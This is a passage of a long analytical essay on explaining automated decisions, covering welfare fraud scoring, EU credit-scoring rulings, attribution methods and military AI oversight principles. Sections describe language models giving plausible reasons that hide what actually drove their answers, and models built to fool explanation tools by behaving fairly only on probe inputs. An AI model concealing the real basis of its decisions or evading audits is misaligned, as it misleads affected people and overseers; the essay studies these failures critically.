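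The third step is the questionable one. A government might follow every rule even if its citizens can't tell, and it seems odd to call it illegitimate merely because they lack the evidence. Lazar replies that equality is partly a matter of how people understand their relations, so people who can't tell whether others treat them as equals do not enjoy equality. This is probably too strong, since a judge whose fairness is hidden from defendants still treats them fairly. But the defendants depend on her goodwill and would have no remedy if she changed, and that weaker point is enough to support a demand for explanation.

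On this account, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person whose benefit they cut. They do not have to explain every decision, as long as they could do so on request, and explaining the system as a whole is often enough. Citizens need to know which rules a model applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised it, but they do not need its technical details.

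In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases the right on people's strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means having a say in the rules, planning their lives around them, and getting mistakes corrected. In institutions that they cannot avoid and that have power over them, people can do none of this without explanations. She argues that the burden on others is tolerable: officials only have to describe the rules at a high level and give the reasons for them, and the state should provide free experts to help people use that information.

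Indiana's automation of part of its welfare administration clearly shows the need for experts. People received notices that they had failed to cooperate, but no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme supports the view that a general explanation can be enough. The government's algorithm spread people's annual income evenly over the year to work out whether they had received too much in benefits. This produced false debts for people with seasonal or irregular work. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

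Lazar's and Vredenburgh's arguments differ over secrecy. The Dutch State feared that people would game SyRI if they knew its warning signs. Lazar concedes that this can be a good reason to withhold details from the people a system assesses, but suggests that officials explain the system to elected representatives in a secure setting. That could have met much of the court's concern about checking the model, but it would not have helped a woman named in a risk report to defend herself. Vredenburgh argues that people should be able to adjust their behaviour to the rules, and that the state may not use a procedure that makes this impossible when a decision imposes serious harm. Her position seems better for decisions about individuals, and Lazar's for judging whether a system should exist at all.

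Amsterdam did well by Lazar's standard of openness, but that settled little about whether the pilot was legitimate. The Participation Council understood the plan well enough to reject it but had no power to stop it. This alone does not make the pilot illegitimate, because elected politicians govern the city, not an advisory committee. Still, an explanation is worth much less to people when those who give it can ignore their response.

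### When proven accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London has objected that accuracy can matter more than explanation. If doctors could explain how one treatment works, but another worked better for unknown reasons, most patients would choose the second, and they would be right. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and requiring an explanation first would only have denied patients that relief.

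Lazar accepts the example but thinks it depends on features of medicine that are often missing elsewhere. Researchers can test a treatment in controlled trials, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to get well.

Welfare fraud detection does poorly on all of these. Amsterdam could test its model to some extent, and before the pilot it had experts re-examine flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. But whether an application deserved investigation is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether a patient survived, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. Marc van Hoof, a lawyer who helps Dutch welfare recipients, told the Pulitzer Center story's reporters that government and people distrust each other. An applicant who needs money quickly also does not share the investigator's interest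 in a thorough check.

Better tests would not remove the need for explanation either. A score can be accurate because it uses data that officials had no right to use, and accuracy figures would not show this.

London's objection is therefore strongest where a system advises someone who is free to ignore it and whose interests it serves. This depends more on the setting than on the profession. If a hospital used a model to decide which patients get scarce beds, the patients' interests would conflict, and patients who were denied one would have a claim to reasons. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a good case against autonomous black-box systems, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

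The objection is also a warning to supporters of explanation, because Smart Check was easy to explain but no better than the caseworkers. A welfare office should not use a model on people unless it can show that the model works, even if it can explain the model clearly.

### When an explanation wins acceptance

Openness about reasons probably also increases perceived legitimacy, as *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues. Governments have an interest in this because people who accept a decision are less likely to appeal it.

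Procedural promises may not easily win over welfare recipients. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study, prompted in part by Smart Check, of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not overcome recipients' basic rejection of such systems. People who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for realistic estimates. A city that surveys all its residents could therefore find wide support for a system that the people it screens reject. However, the study does not show how recipients would react to a good explanation of an actual decision.

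If explanations do increase acceptance, that is good only when the decisions are sound. Suppose a welfare office tests several explanations for a refusal and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints. It may have chosen the clearest explanation or, without anyone intending to deceive, the one that best hides the office's mistakes. The office can't tell which from the number of complaints.

Vredenburgh describes a related danger in how engineers explain complicated models. They often build a simpler model that gives similar results, but it may leave out exactly what is unfair about the original. People who understand the simpler model then have only an illusion of understanding the original. A true explanation can also fail to help. After several employers rejected Kyle Behm, an American job applicant, he learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father,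 a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have that kind of help and would probably have taken the score as a fair judgment of themselves.

A better test of an explanation would include decisions the researchers know are wrong. If people accept those as readily as the correct ones, the explanation has made them more compliant but not better informed. A useful explanation should make bad decisions harder to accept, as happened when the Finnish loan applicant learned what had counted against him.

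## Credit scoring: what an explanation must contain

European data protection law gives people a right to learn how an automated system refused them credit. Lawyers argued for years over how much this right covers, until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on two credit-scoring cases, in 2023 and 2025. The Court described what an explanation must achieve but largely left the method to companies and national courts. It is unclear whether some of the methods engineers use most often meet the Court's requirements.

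### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

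Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions under Article 22, it adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without waiting for a request.

None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase appears only in recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding on their own. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) reviews the resulting dispute. Selbst and Powles, among others, thought that the articles created such a right anyway. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi thought that people could demand only a general description of the system, not the reasons for the decision in their own case. As a compromise, a 2020 study for the European Parliament, cited in *Unlocking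 the Black Box* (Pavlidis, 2024), recommended that companies make their best effort to name the factors behind an unfavourable decision.

### When a score is already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the judgment, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The lender could not have explained much either, because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates a score. Each company could therefore have left the explanation to the other.

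The CJEU (2023) closed this gap in December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The article applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court considered "decision" broad enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the score had a significant effect because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refused a loan when it was low. So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency makes an automated decision by calculating it.

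The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the agency then needs one of the permitted grounds whether or not anyone complains. The CJEU left the German court to check whether Germany's law on scoring was a valid ground, and noted that the German court had serious doubts about it.

Under the ruling, a credit score remains an automated decision even when a bank employee signs every refusal, if she nearly always follows the score. Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied this reasoning to software that the public employment service used to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. It set aside a lower court's ruling that had relied on advisers making the final decision.

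It is harder to establish how strongly a lender relies on a score. A careful loan officer may refuse most people with low scores based on her own review of the file, which often shows the same arrears that lowered the score. The most informative cases are the ones where the score and the rest of the file support different decisions. If officers follow the score even then, they are drawing strongly on it. The Court set no percentage, so a lender whose officers overrule the score fairly often can't be sure whether it still draws strongly on the score.

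### What the person must learn

The 2025 case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her, however, indicated that her credit was very good.

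An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused, and she sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who thought she should get her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

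The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the old dispute in favour of "a genuine right to an explanation". The Court derived this right from the right to contest a decision, using the same argument as the voluntary 2019 ethics guidelines, and so made the principle part of its interpretation of binding law.

According to the CJEU, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, and she must be able to understand which of her data it used. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Even an accurate formula may leave most people unsure what to object to. "Equal weighting" was short but explained almost nothing to CK, and the Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was untrue.

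The Court also held that complexity does not release a company from its duty to explain. This is stricter than the 2019 guidelines, which accepted records and audits where nobody could explain a model. It is also stricter than the best-effort duty in the European Parliament's study. A lender that can't explain its model therefore has a legal problem if it uses the model for decisions under Article 22.

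CK got less help with checking whether an explanation is true. She may inspect her data for mistakes, and if the score behind the refusal differed from the one she received, the agency must explain the difference. But she has no automatic right to see other people's scores, which the expert considered necessary for a proper check. The contradiction in her case was obvious, but a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal would have been much harder to detect.

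### How trade secrets are weighed

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country may not decide this in advance. Secrecy cannot justify withholding everything, and a company that claims it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person gets.

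The Dutch State had refused to show SyRI's risk model even to the judges, which a credit agency can't do under the 2025 ruling. The procedure still depends on the authority having staff who can assess a scoring model, and Nannini reports that scholars doubt whether regulators have the expertise. It can also be very slow, as more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment.

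The conflict between explaining credit decisions and protecting trade secrets should often be smaller than companies suggest. An agency can tell an applicant that two missed payments counted against her without revealing its formula. The risk is greater if competitors can reconstruct the model from thousands of detailed explanations, but the agency can then object to that level of detail rather than to explaining at all.

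### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would turn the article from a prohibition with exceptions into something closer to a permission, and could make automated decisions the default in credit. Member states seem to have had doubts too. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text from the Council, where their governments negotiate, that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure.

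A smaller change, concerning decisions that are "necessary" for a contract, was still in a May 2026 draft by the Council of the EU (2026). The draft's recital on Article 22 would let a company use a fully automated decision even if a human could have made it. This matters a lot for lenders, who can hardly call automated refusals necessary on a strict reading of the current text, because bank employees decided on loans long before computers did.

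The same draft would let companies charge for or refuse access requests made with abusive intent, for example to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation. The recital also mentions requests intended to adversely affect court proceedings. Stopping people from manufacturing claims is reasonable, but a lender might also try to call a request abusive when an applicant wants an explanation because she may sue, even though she is using the right for the purpose the CJEU intended.

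Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has its own position, which is expected in February. Until both sides agree on a new law, the current article and both rulings apply.

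### Models that people can read

A small invented example makes it easier to compare the techniques a lender could use. The model's only inputs are whether an applicant has a low income and whether they have past arrears, meaning they once fell behind on payments. The lender grants the loan if the approval probability is 0.55 or above. The model gives the following probabilities.

| | No past arrears | Past arrears |
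|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Low income | 0.60 | 0.30 |

An applicant with a low income and past arrears gets 0.30, so the lender refuses her.

This table is an inherently interpretable model, because anyone who can read it can see where the 0.30 came from. Real interpretable models are larger, and include short decision trees, lists of rules, and scorecards that add up points. They help the lender meet the Court's demand for an explanation of the procedure actually applied, because the lender can read the reasons from the model instead of guessing at them. But the lender still has to write an explanation, because sending the applicant a forty-line scorecard would be much like the description of every step that the Court found insufficient.

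### Feature attribution

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. It is useful mainly for models too complicated to understand by reading them.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a model's output for one application by testing the model on many altered copies of it. The software records the output for each copy and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of the inputs. Copies that resemble the real application count more in the fitting. The weights in the simple model are the explanation.

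Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, the method starts from a baseline, here an applicant with an ordinary income and no arrears. It then switches the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time and notes how much each switch changes the output. Since the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders:

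| Order | Change due to income | Change due to arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.70 to 0.60: −0.10 | 0.60 to 0.30: −0.30 |
| Arrears first | 0.50 to 0.30: −0.20 | 0.70 to 0.50: −0.20 |
| Average | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The two attributions add up to −0.40, which is the whole fall from 0.70 to 0.30. In general, if v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values, the Shapley value of input i among n inputs is

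φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Twenty inputs already have more than a million such combinations, so for most complicated models the software has to estimate the values.

An applicant can learn from an attribution which of her data counted and in which direction, and the Court wants her to know at least which data counted. A clean payment record would have raised the model's output from 0.30 to 0.60, a gain of 0.30, and a higher income would have added 0.20, but she might take the attributions to mean gains of 0.25 and 0.15. The attributions are smaller because low income and arrears together lower the output by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits the extra reduction between them. She also can't tell from the two attributions whether either change would have got her the loan.

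### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. For the same applicant, it could be "You would have received the loan, even with your present income, if you had never been in arrears." Without the arrears, her probability would have been 0.60. An ordinary income alone would have raised it only to 0.50, and she would still have been refused.

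Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for the GDPR in 2017, partly because a company can give one without revealing its model. The CJEU came close to endorsing them when it suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. It did not set a general rule that one counterfactual is always enough.

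The lender can easily check its statement by running the model again. The applicant also gets a specific claim to dispute. She can't undo past arrears, but she can object if they belonged to somebody else.

The main weakness of counterfactual explanations is that several can be true at once, and the lender chooses which to mention. The Finnish applicant would have got his loan if he had been either a woman or a Swedish speaker. A lender that revealed only the effect of his language would have told the truth but hidden the sex discrimination. A single counterfactual also doesn't show which other data the lender used. To meet the Court's test, a lender should probably list the data used in the score and give several counterfactuals, including any that involve a protected characteristic.

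### When explanations disagree

Even the two-input example has more than one correct attribution. LIME gives the same −0.15 and −0.25 as the Shapley method if it weights all four combinations equally. As it gives more weight to cases close to the applicant, its attributions approach −0.20 and −0.30. Somebody has to choose the width of the neighbourhood that counts as close, and neither the model nor the law determines that choice.

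The choice of baseline can matter even more. Suppose the lender compares her with applicants who have ordinary incomes and past arrears. The starting point is now 0.50, her arrears explain none of the difference, and her income explains all of it. The applicant and the model are the same, and the arithmetic is right both times, but the main reason for the refusal changes from arrears to income.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues applied six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of Shapley values, to models trained on several datasets, one of them about credit in Germany. The methods often disagreed about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the person. The data scientists in the study had no principled way to settle such conflicts and tended to rely on rules of thumb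 or a favourite method.

Explanation methods may disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement does not mean that every method is wrong. But the lender picks the method and has an interest in how the refusal looks. An applicant who receives one list of factors cannot tell that another standard tool would have produced a different one.

A dishonest lender could go further and design a model to mislead the tools that explain it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but not when an input looked artificial. Because LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial cases, they often named harmless factors as the main reasons for its decisions. Such an explanation would clearly fail the Court's test, but an applicant could not tell this from reading it.

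Explanations can be inadequate even when everybody is honest. Nannini cites research that found that explanation tools have trouble producing the contrasts and step-by-step justifications the GDPR seems to require, and that their results can be unstable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, common methods such as Shapley values can do no better than random guessing at predicting how changing an input would affect the output. Running the model with the changed input is therefore a better way to show an applicant what would have helped her.

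### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks the search for better explanations of black-box models is mostly a mistake. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that an explanation separate from the model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it.

Rudin also denies that lenders must give up accuracy to use an interpretable model. For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or missed payments, many different models usually predict about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough to read. A 2018 competition provides some evidence for this in credit scoring. The scoring company FICO asked entrants to explain black-box models of loan risk. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and reported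 that it was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried.

One reply is that the result may not carry over to other data. Nobody has a short scorecard for reading X-rays or letters, and Nannini notes that some researchers still expect a model to lose accuracy when they force it to be interpretable. Good interpretable models can also take more time and skill to build. These objections are fair for images and text but much weaker for an ordinary credit score. A lender that wants to use a black box on a table of incomes and payment records should at least have compared it with a simple model.

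A more serious limit is that usually only a model's developers read it. Rudin's approach removes the risk that the explanation misdescribes the model, which is a large gain under the Court's test. But it doesn't make the lender communicate the reasons, as the Finnish case showed, or make the model fair, as Amsterdam found.

### Reasons from a language model

A lender could also let a large language model assess applications and ask it to justify each refusal. The answer would be short, fluent and suited to the applicant, so it could easily be clear enough for the Court. But it might not be accurate, because the model generates its reasons as further text, and nothing guarantees that they match the process that led to the refusal.

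Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always (A). On later questions, the models often chose (A) even when it was wrong, and their plausible explanations practically never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic researchers found a similar problem in the reasoning that models write out before they answer, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When models relied on a hint in the question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In lending, the unmentioned influence might be a name that suggests an applicant's ethnic origin, while the stated reason is her payment record. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but a lender would have to show this for its own system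 and kind of decision.

People invent reasons too. A loan officer may sincerely cite a thin credit history when she refused an applicant because she disliked his manner. Nannini describes an argument by the philosophers Jongepier and Keymolen that human and automated decisions should meet the same standard of justification. This is a good reason to demand more from loan officers, but it doesn't help the lender under Article 15, which gives the applicant a right to know how the company actually processed his data. He can't learn that from a persuasive justification that played no part in the refusal.

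The lender can test the model's stated reason for a refusal. If the stated reason is past arrears, the lender can delete them from the application and run it again, several times if the output varies. If the result is still a refusal, the explanation was at best incomplete. If the result is now an approval, the arrears did matter, but something unmentioned may have mattered too. The lender should therefore also vary the name, address and other details that ought to make no difference. A language model could then usefully turn the results into a plain letter. The explanation in it would be based on the tests, with the model's stated reason used only to decide what to test first.

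## Military principles: human oversight and lawful use

Under military principles for AI, explanations are meant for the people who build, approve and operate a system, who are also expected to keep its use lawful. This is because someone an army mistakes for an enemy fighter normally cannot object before the attack and may not survive it, whereas a person refused credit can ask for the reasons and go to court.

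### Three sets of principles

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its 2023 directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) repeats them in full and requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them.

NATO adopted six principles in October 2021 as part of its first AI strategy. Some sentences match the American ones almost word for word, but NATO's list begins with lawfulness, which is not on the American list.

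The UK published five principles in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, turns them into instructions for staff.

| Subject | United States | NATO | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | The same judgment and care, with clear human responsibility so that somebody is accountable | Clearly established human responsibility, with defined means of human control over the whole life cycle |
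| Explanation | Relevant personnel understand the technology well enough, and can audit methods and data sources | Applications are appropriately understandable and transparent | Relevant individuals understand systems and their outputs, and designers build in ways to make this possible |
| Bias | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Proactive steps to minimise it, in applications and in data sets | Proactive steps against unintended bias and harm, including when systems learn, change or move to a new use |
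| Reliability | Well-defined uses, with testing across the life cycle | The same, with NATO or national certification | Demonstrably reliable, robust and secure systems |
| Stopping a system | People can disengage or deactivate it | The same, with appropriate human-machine interaction | Part of human control, under responsibility |
| Lawfulness | Outside the five principles, in separate rules | A principle of its own, covering national and international law | Outside the five principles, in a separate part of JSP 936 |

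None of the three lists includes a commitment to give reasons to people whom the system targets or watches. This is understandable in war, where an explanation could warn an enemy, but it changes the purpose of explanation. Under the European guidelines of 2019, people need reasons so that they can contest a decision, whereas under the military principles an operator needs them to decide whether to trust an output. An operator who can't tell why the software marked a lorry as a rocket launcher can only accept the mark or ignore it.

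The principles on bias are less detailed. The American one is titled "equitable" but does not mention groups or comparisons between them. The main concern with software that identifies fighters is that it may wrongly pick out some civilians more often than others, such as farmers in a region where many of them carry rifles. The British wording comes closest to bias monitoring because it also covers what happens after a system has changed or moved.

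The American list does not mention lawfulness, but Directive 3000.09 separately requires anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to follow the law of war, applicable treaties and the rules of engagement. NATO had a practical reason to mention it explicitly, since its members have joined different treaties. For example, the UK is a party to the 1977 protocol that sets out most of the rules on attacks, but the United States is not.

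JSP 936 is stricter in form than a list of principles, because staff have to do whatever it says they "must" do. But its cover note calls it in many ways an "aiming point", as many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to reach compliance. The ministry also declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, so JSP 936 does not say whether a particular kind of weapon is off limits. The ministry's reasoning is that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and that almost any concept could probably be delivered responsibly.

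### What the law of war asks of people

Three rules of the law of war matter most for AI in targeting. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take practical steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

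Suppose software watching drone video marks a lorry beside a market as carrying rockets, with 90% confidence. An officer considering a strike must first decide whether the lorry is a military target. The 90% figure probably comes from tests on other images, so she may want a second source. She must then weigh the likely deaths in the market against the value of destroying the rockets. That value might be small on a quiet front and large an hour before an expected attack. Finally, she must consider whether she could wait until the lorry leaves the market or use a smaller weapon.

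Software can help with all of this, for instance by counting the people nearby or estimating the blast, but there are good reasons to leave the decision to a person. The 1977 protocol addresses its precautions to those who plan or decide on an attack, and the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* holds that the duties of distinction and proportionality bind people, not weapons. Proportionality also has no fixed ratio for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. A developer who programs one has in effect made the judgment in advance, without knowing the circumstances of the particular attack. And if an attack is a crime, a court can try the officer but not the software. Human Rights Watch (2023) accordingly calls human judgment essential for complying with the law of war.

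The argument holds only if a person actually judges. An officer who sees only the marked lorry and has twenty seconds to respond can't weigh anything, and automation bias makes her likely to follow the mark.

### Appropriate judgment and meaningful control

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the first version, issued in 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations. Neither version of the directive defines it, as the Arms Control Association pointed out in 2023.

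In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, since the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. It also distinguished judgment about the use of force from manual control of the weapon. The directive therefore doesn't require a human in the loop. Many warships, for example, carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. The captain exercises judgment by deciding when to switch the gun to automatic and which directions it covers.

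The scrutiny a weapon gets under the directive depends mostly on its type. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before it is fielded. Guns like the captain's are exempt if an operator supervises them and they defend against sudden attacks by engaging objects such as missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt.

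The directive also sets more specific requirements. Operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and switch functions off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit the technology and its data sources, and get explanations of them. If an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or intended operating environment change substantially, it needs a new senior review. The military services must also monitor for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing, which amounts to a duty to look for data drift.

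The British organisation Article 36 introduced the rival term, "meaningful human control", in 2013, and campaigners and many governments have adopted it. They usually mean that the person using a weapon understands how it works, knows enough about the target and its surroundings, and can either intervene or keep the weapon within tight limits of time and place. This is a minimum for every weapon, whereas an "appropriate" level of judgment could be very low in some settings. The control or the limits must also last until the weapon strikes, but a commander could argue that she completed her judgment before launch.

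The two standards would probably lead to the same conclusion about the captain's gun. They are more likely to differ over a drone that spends six hours searching a large area for a certain model of military truck. A commander might say she exercised judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the model. Supporters of meaningful control would object that she did not know who would be standing next to the truck in the fifth hour.

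The difference in wording can still mislead. JSP 936 bases British policy on meaningful human control, but adds that people exercise it through "context-appropriate human involvement", which allows much of the same flexibility as American policy. The term "autonomous weapons" also has no agreed meaning, which *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) identifies as a critical gap.

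### Whether the law needs a human at every step

A common reply to the argument for oversight is that the law of war limits the effects of an attack but has no rule about how much of it a person must carry out. Navies, for example, lawfully use torpedoes that steer themselves to a ship after launch. On this view, a commander fulfils her duties by choosing a weapon she has good reason to think will hit only lawful targets where and when she uses it.

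The reply also has a humanitarian side. Soldiers are frightened, tired and sometimes vengeful. Ramos (2026), a veteran of a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People*, but the title itself describes a fatal human mistake. If a machine made fewer such mistakes, requiring a person to approve every shot could lead to more deaths among the civilians the law exists to protect.

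This reply is right about the single shot, but it goes too far in treating the law as concerned only with effects. Precautions are duties about conduct, so an officer who fires at a building without checking who is inside has broken the rule even if only soldiers are there. The duty to call off an attack when circumstances change also means little if neither a person nor the weapon can detect the change.

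A decision made in advance also depends on predicting how the weapon will behave. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that the military case for AI-enabled autonomy is serious, since AI processes information faster than any human team. But developers train such software instead of programming it, and nobody can reliably predict its behaviour in conditions unlike its training. The report's main concern is proposals to extend autonomous targeting from the narrow setting of air defence to ground operations and cities.

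The law seems to require human judgment before force is used, but not at one fixed point. An early judgment accounts for less of what may happen as the mission gets longer, the area wider and the number of civilians larger. The European guidelines apply a similar rule to civilian AI, calling for more testing when there is less oversight. In war, the tests are harder to trust because an enemy will deliberately change its appearance to defeat the software.

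### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The American debate changed in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. Under the strategy, the department's "Responsible AI" programme for applying the five principles now includes using models free from company policies that might limit lawful military uses. Hegseth also ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). In June, President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

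AI companies normally sell their models with a usage policy that lists what customers may not do. An "any lawful use" clause makes the law the only limit, and the department's own lawyers are usually the first to say what the law permits.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In a February 2026 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he acknowledged that such weapons might one day be needed. He also argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

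The department replied that it had no interest in either use. It said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. When the two sides failed to agree, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger government systems.

The two exceptions differ in how much they add to a "lawful use" standard. A weapon that cannot tell fighters from civilians would be unlawful to use among civilians anyway, so the department can argue that the first exception adds little. It would still matter in practice, because somebody has to judge how reliable a model is, and a developer may know of weaknesses that a military user doesn't. The second exception adds more, because if buying the records is lawful, a contract that permits any lawful use also permits analysing them with AI, whatever the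 department currently intends.

The government also has a serious argument about legitimacy. Nobody elected Anthropic, and an officer can't depend on a supplier that might refuse during an operation. That is clearly a reason to buy from another company. Whether it justified the designation was a separate question, and two courts considered different versions of it.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) notes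 that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Both cases concerned the designations, so neither settled how far the law allows autonomous weapons or the mass analysis of purchased data.

### Approval at speed, and a Senate bill

Neither side in that dispute proposed removing people from targeting today, but a person can be present and still contribute little. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's House hearing on 16 September 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covered both autonomous weapons and software that supports targeting decisions. The witness list included Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that witnesses told Congress that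 day that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

In a hypothetical case, software proposes 300 targets a day and one team reviews them over ten hours, which leaves two minutes per target. The team approves every strike, so there is a human in the loop, but two minutes may be too short to find out that a set of coordinates comes from an old map. Software that only recommends targets may also fall outside Directive 3000.09, which applies only to weapon systems.

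Congress has little information about how human oversight of military AI works in practice. During the war with Iran in 2026, US officials told Reuters that the American military was probably involved in a strike on a girls' school, which local authorities said killed more than 170 civilians. This does not establish that AI chose the target. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress lacked the detail to know whether a person is always involved in approving strikes, and that he wasn't looking for that kind of detail.

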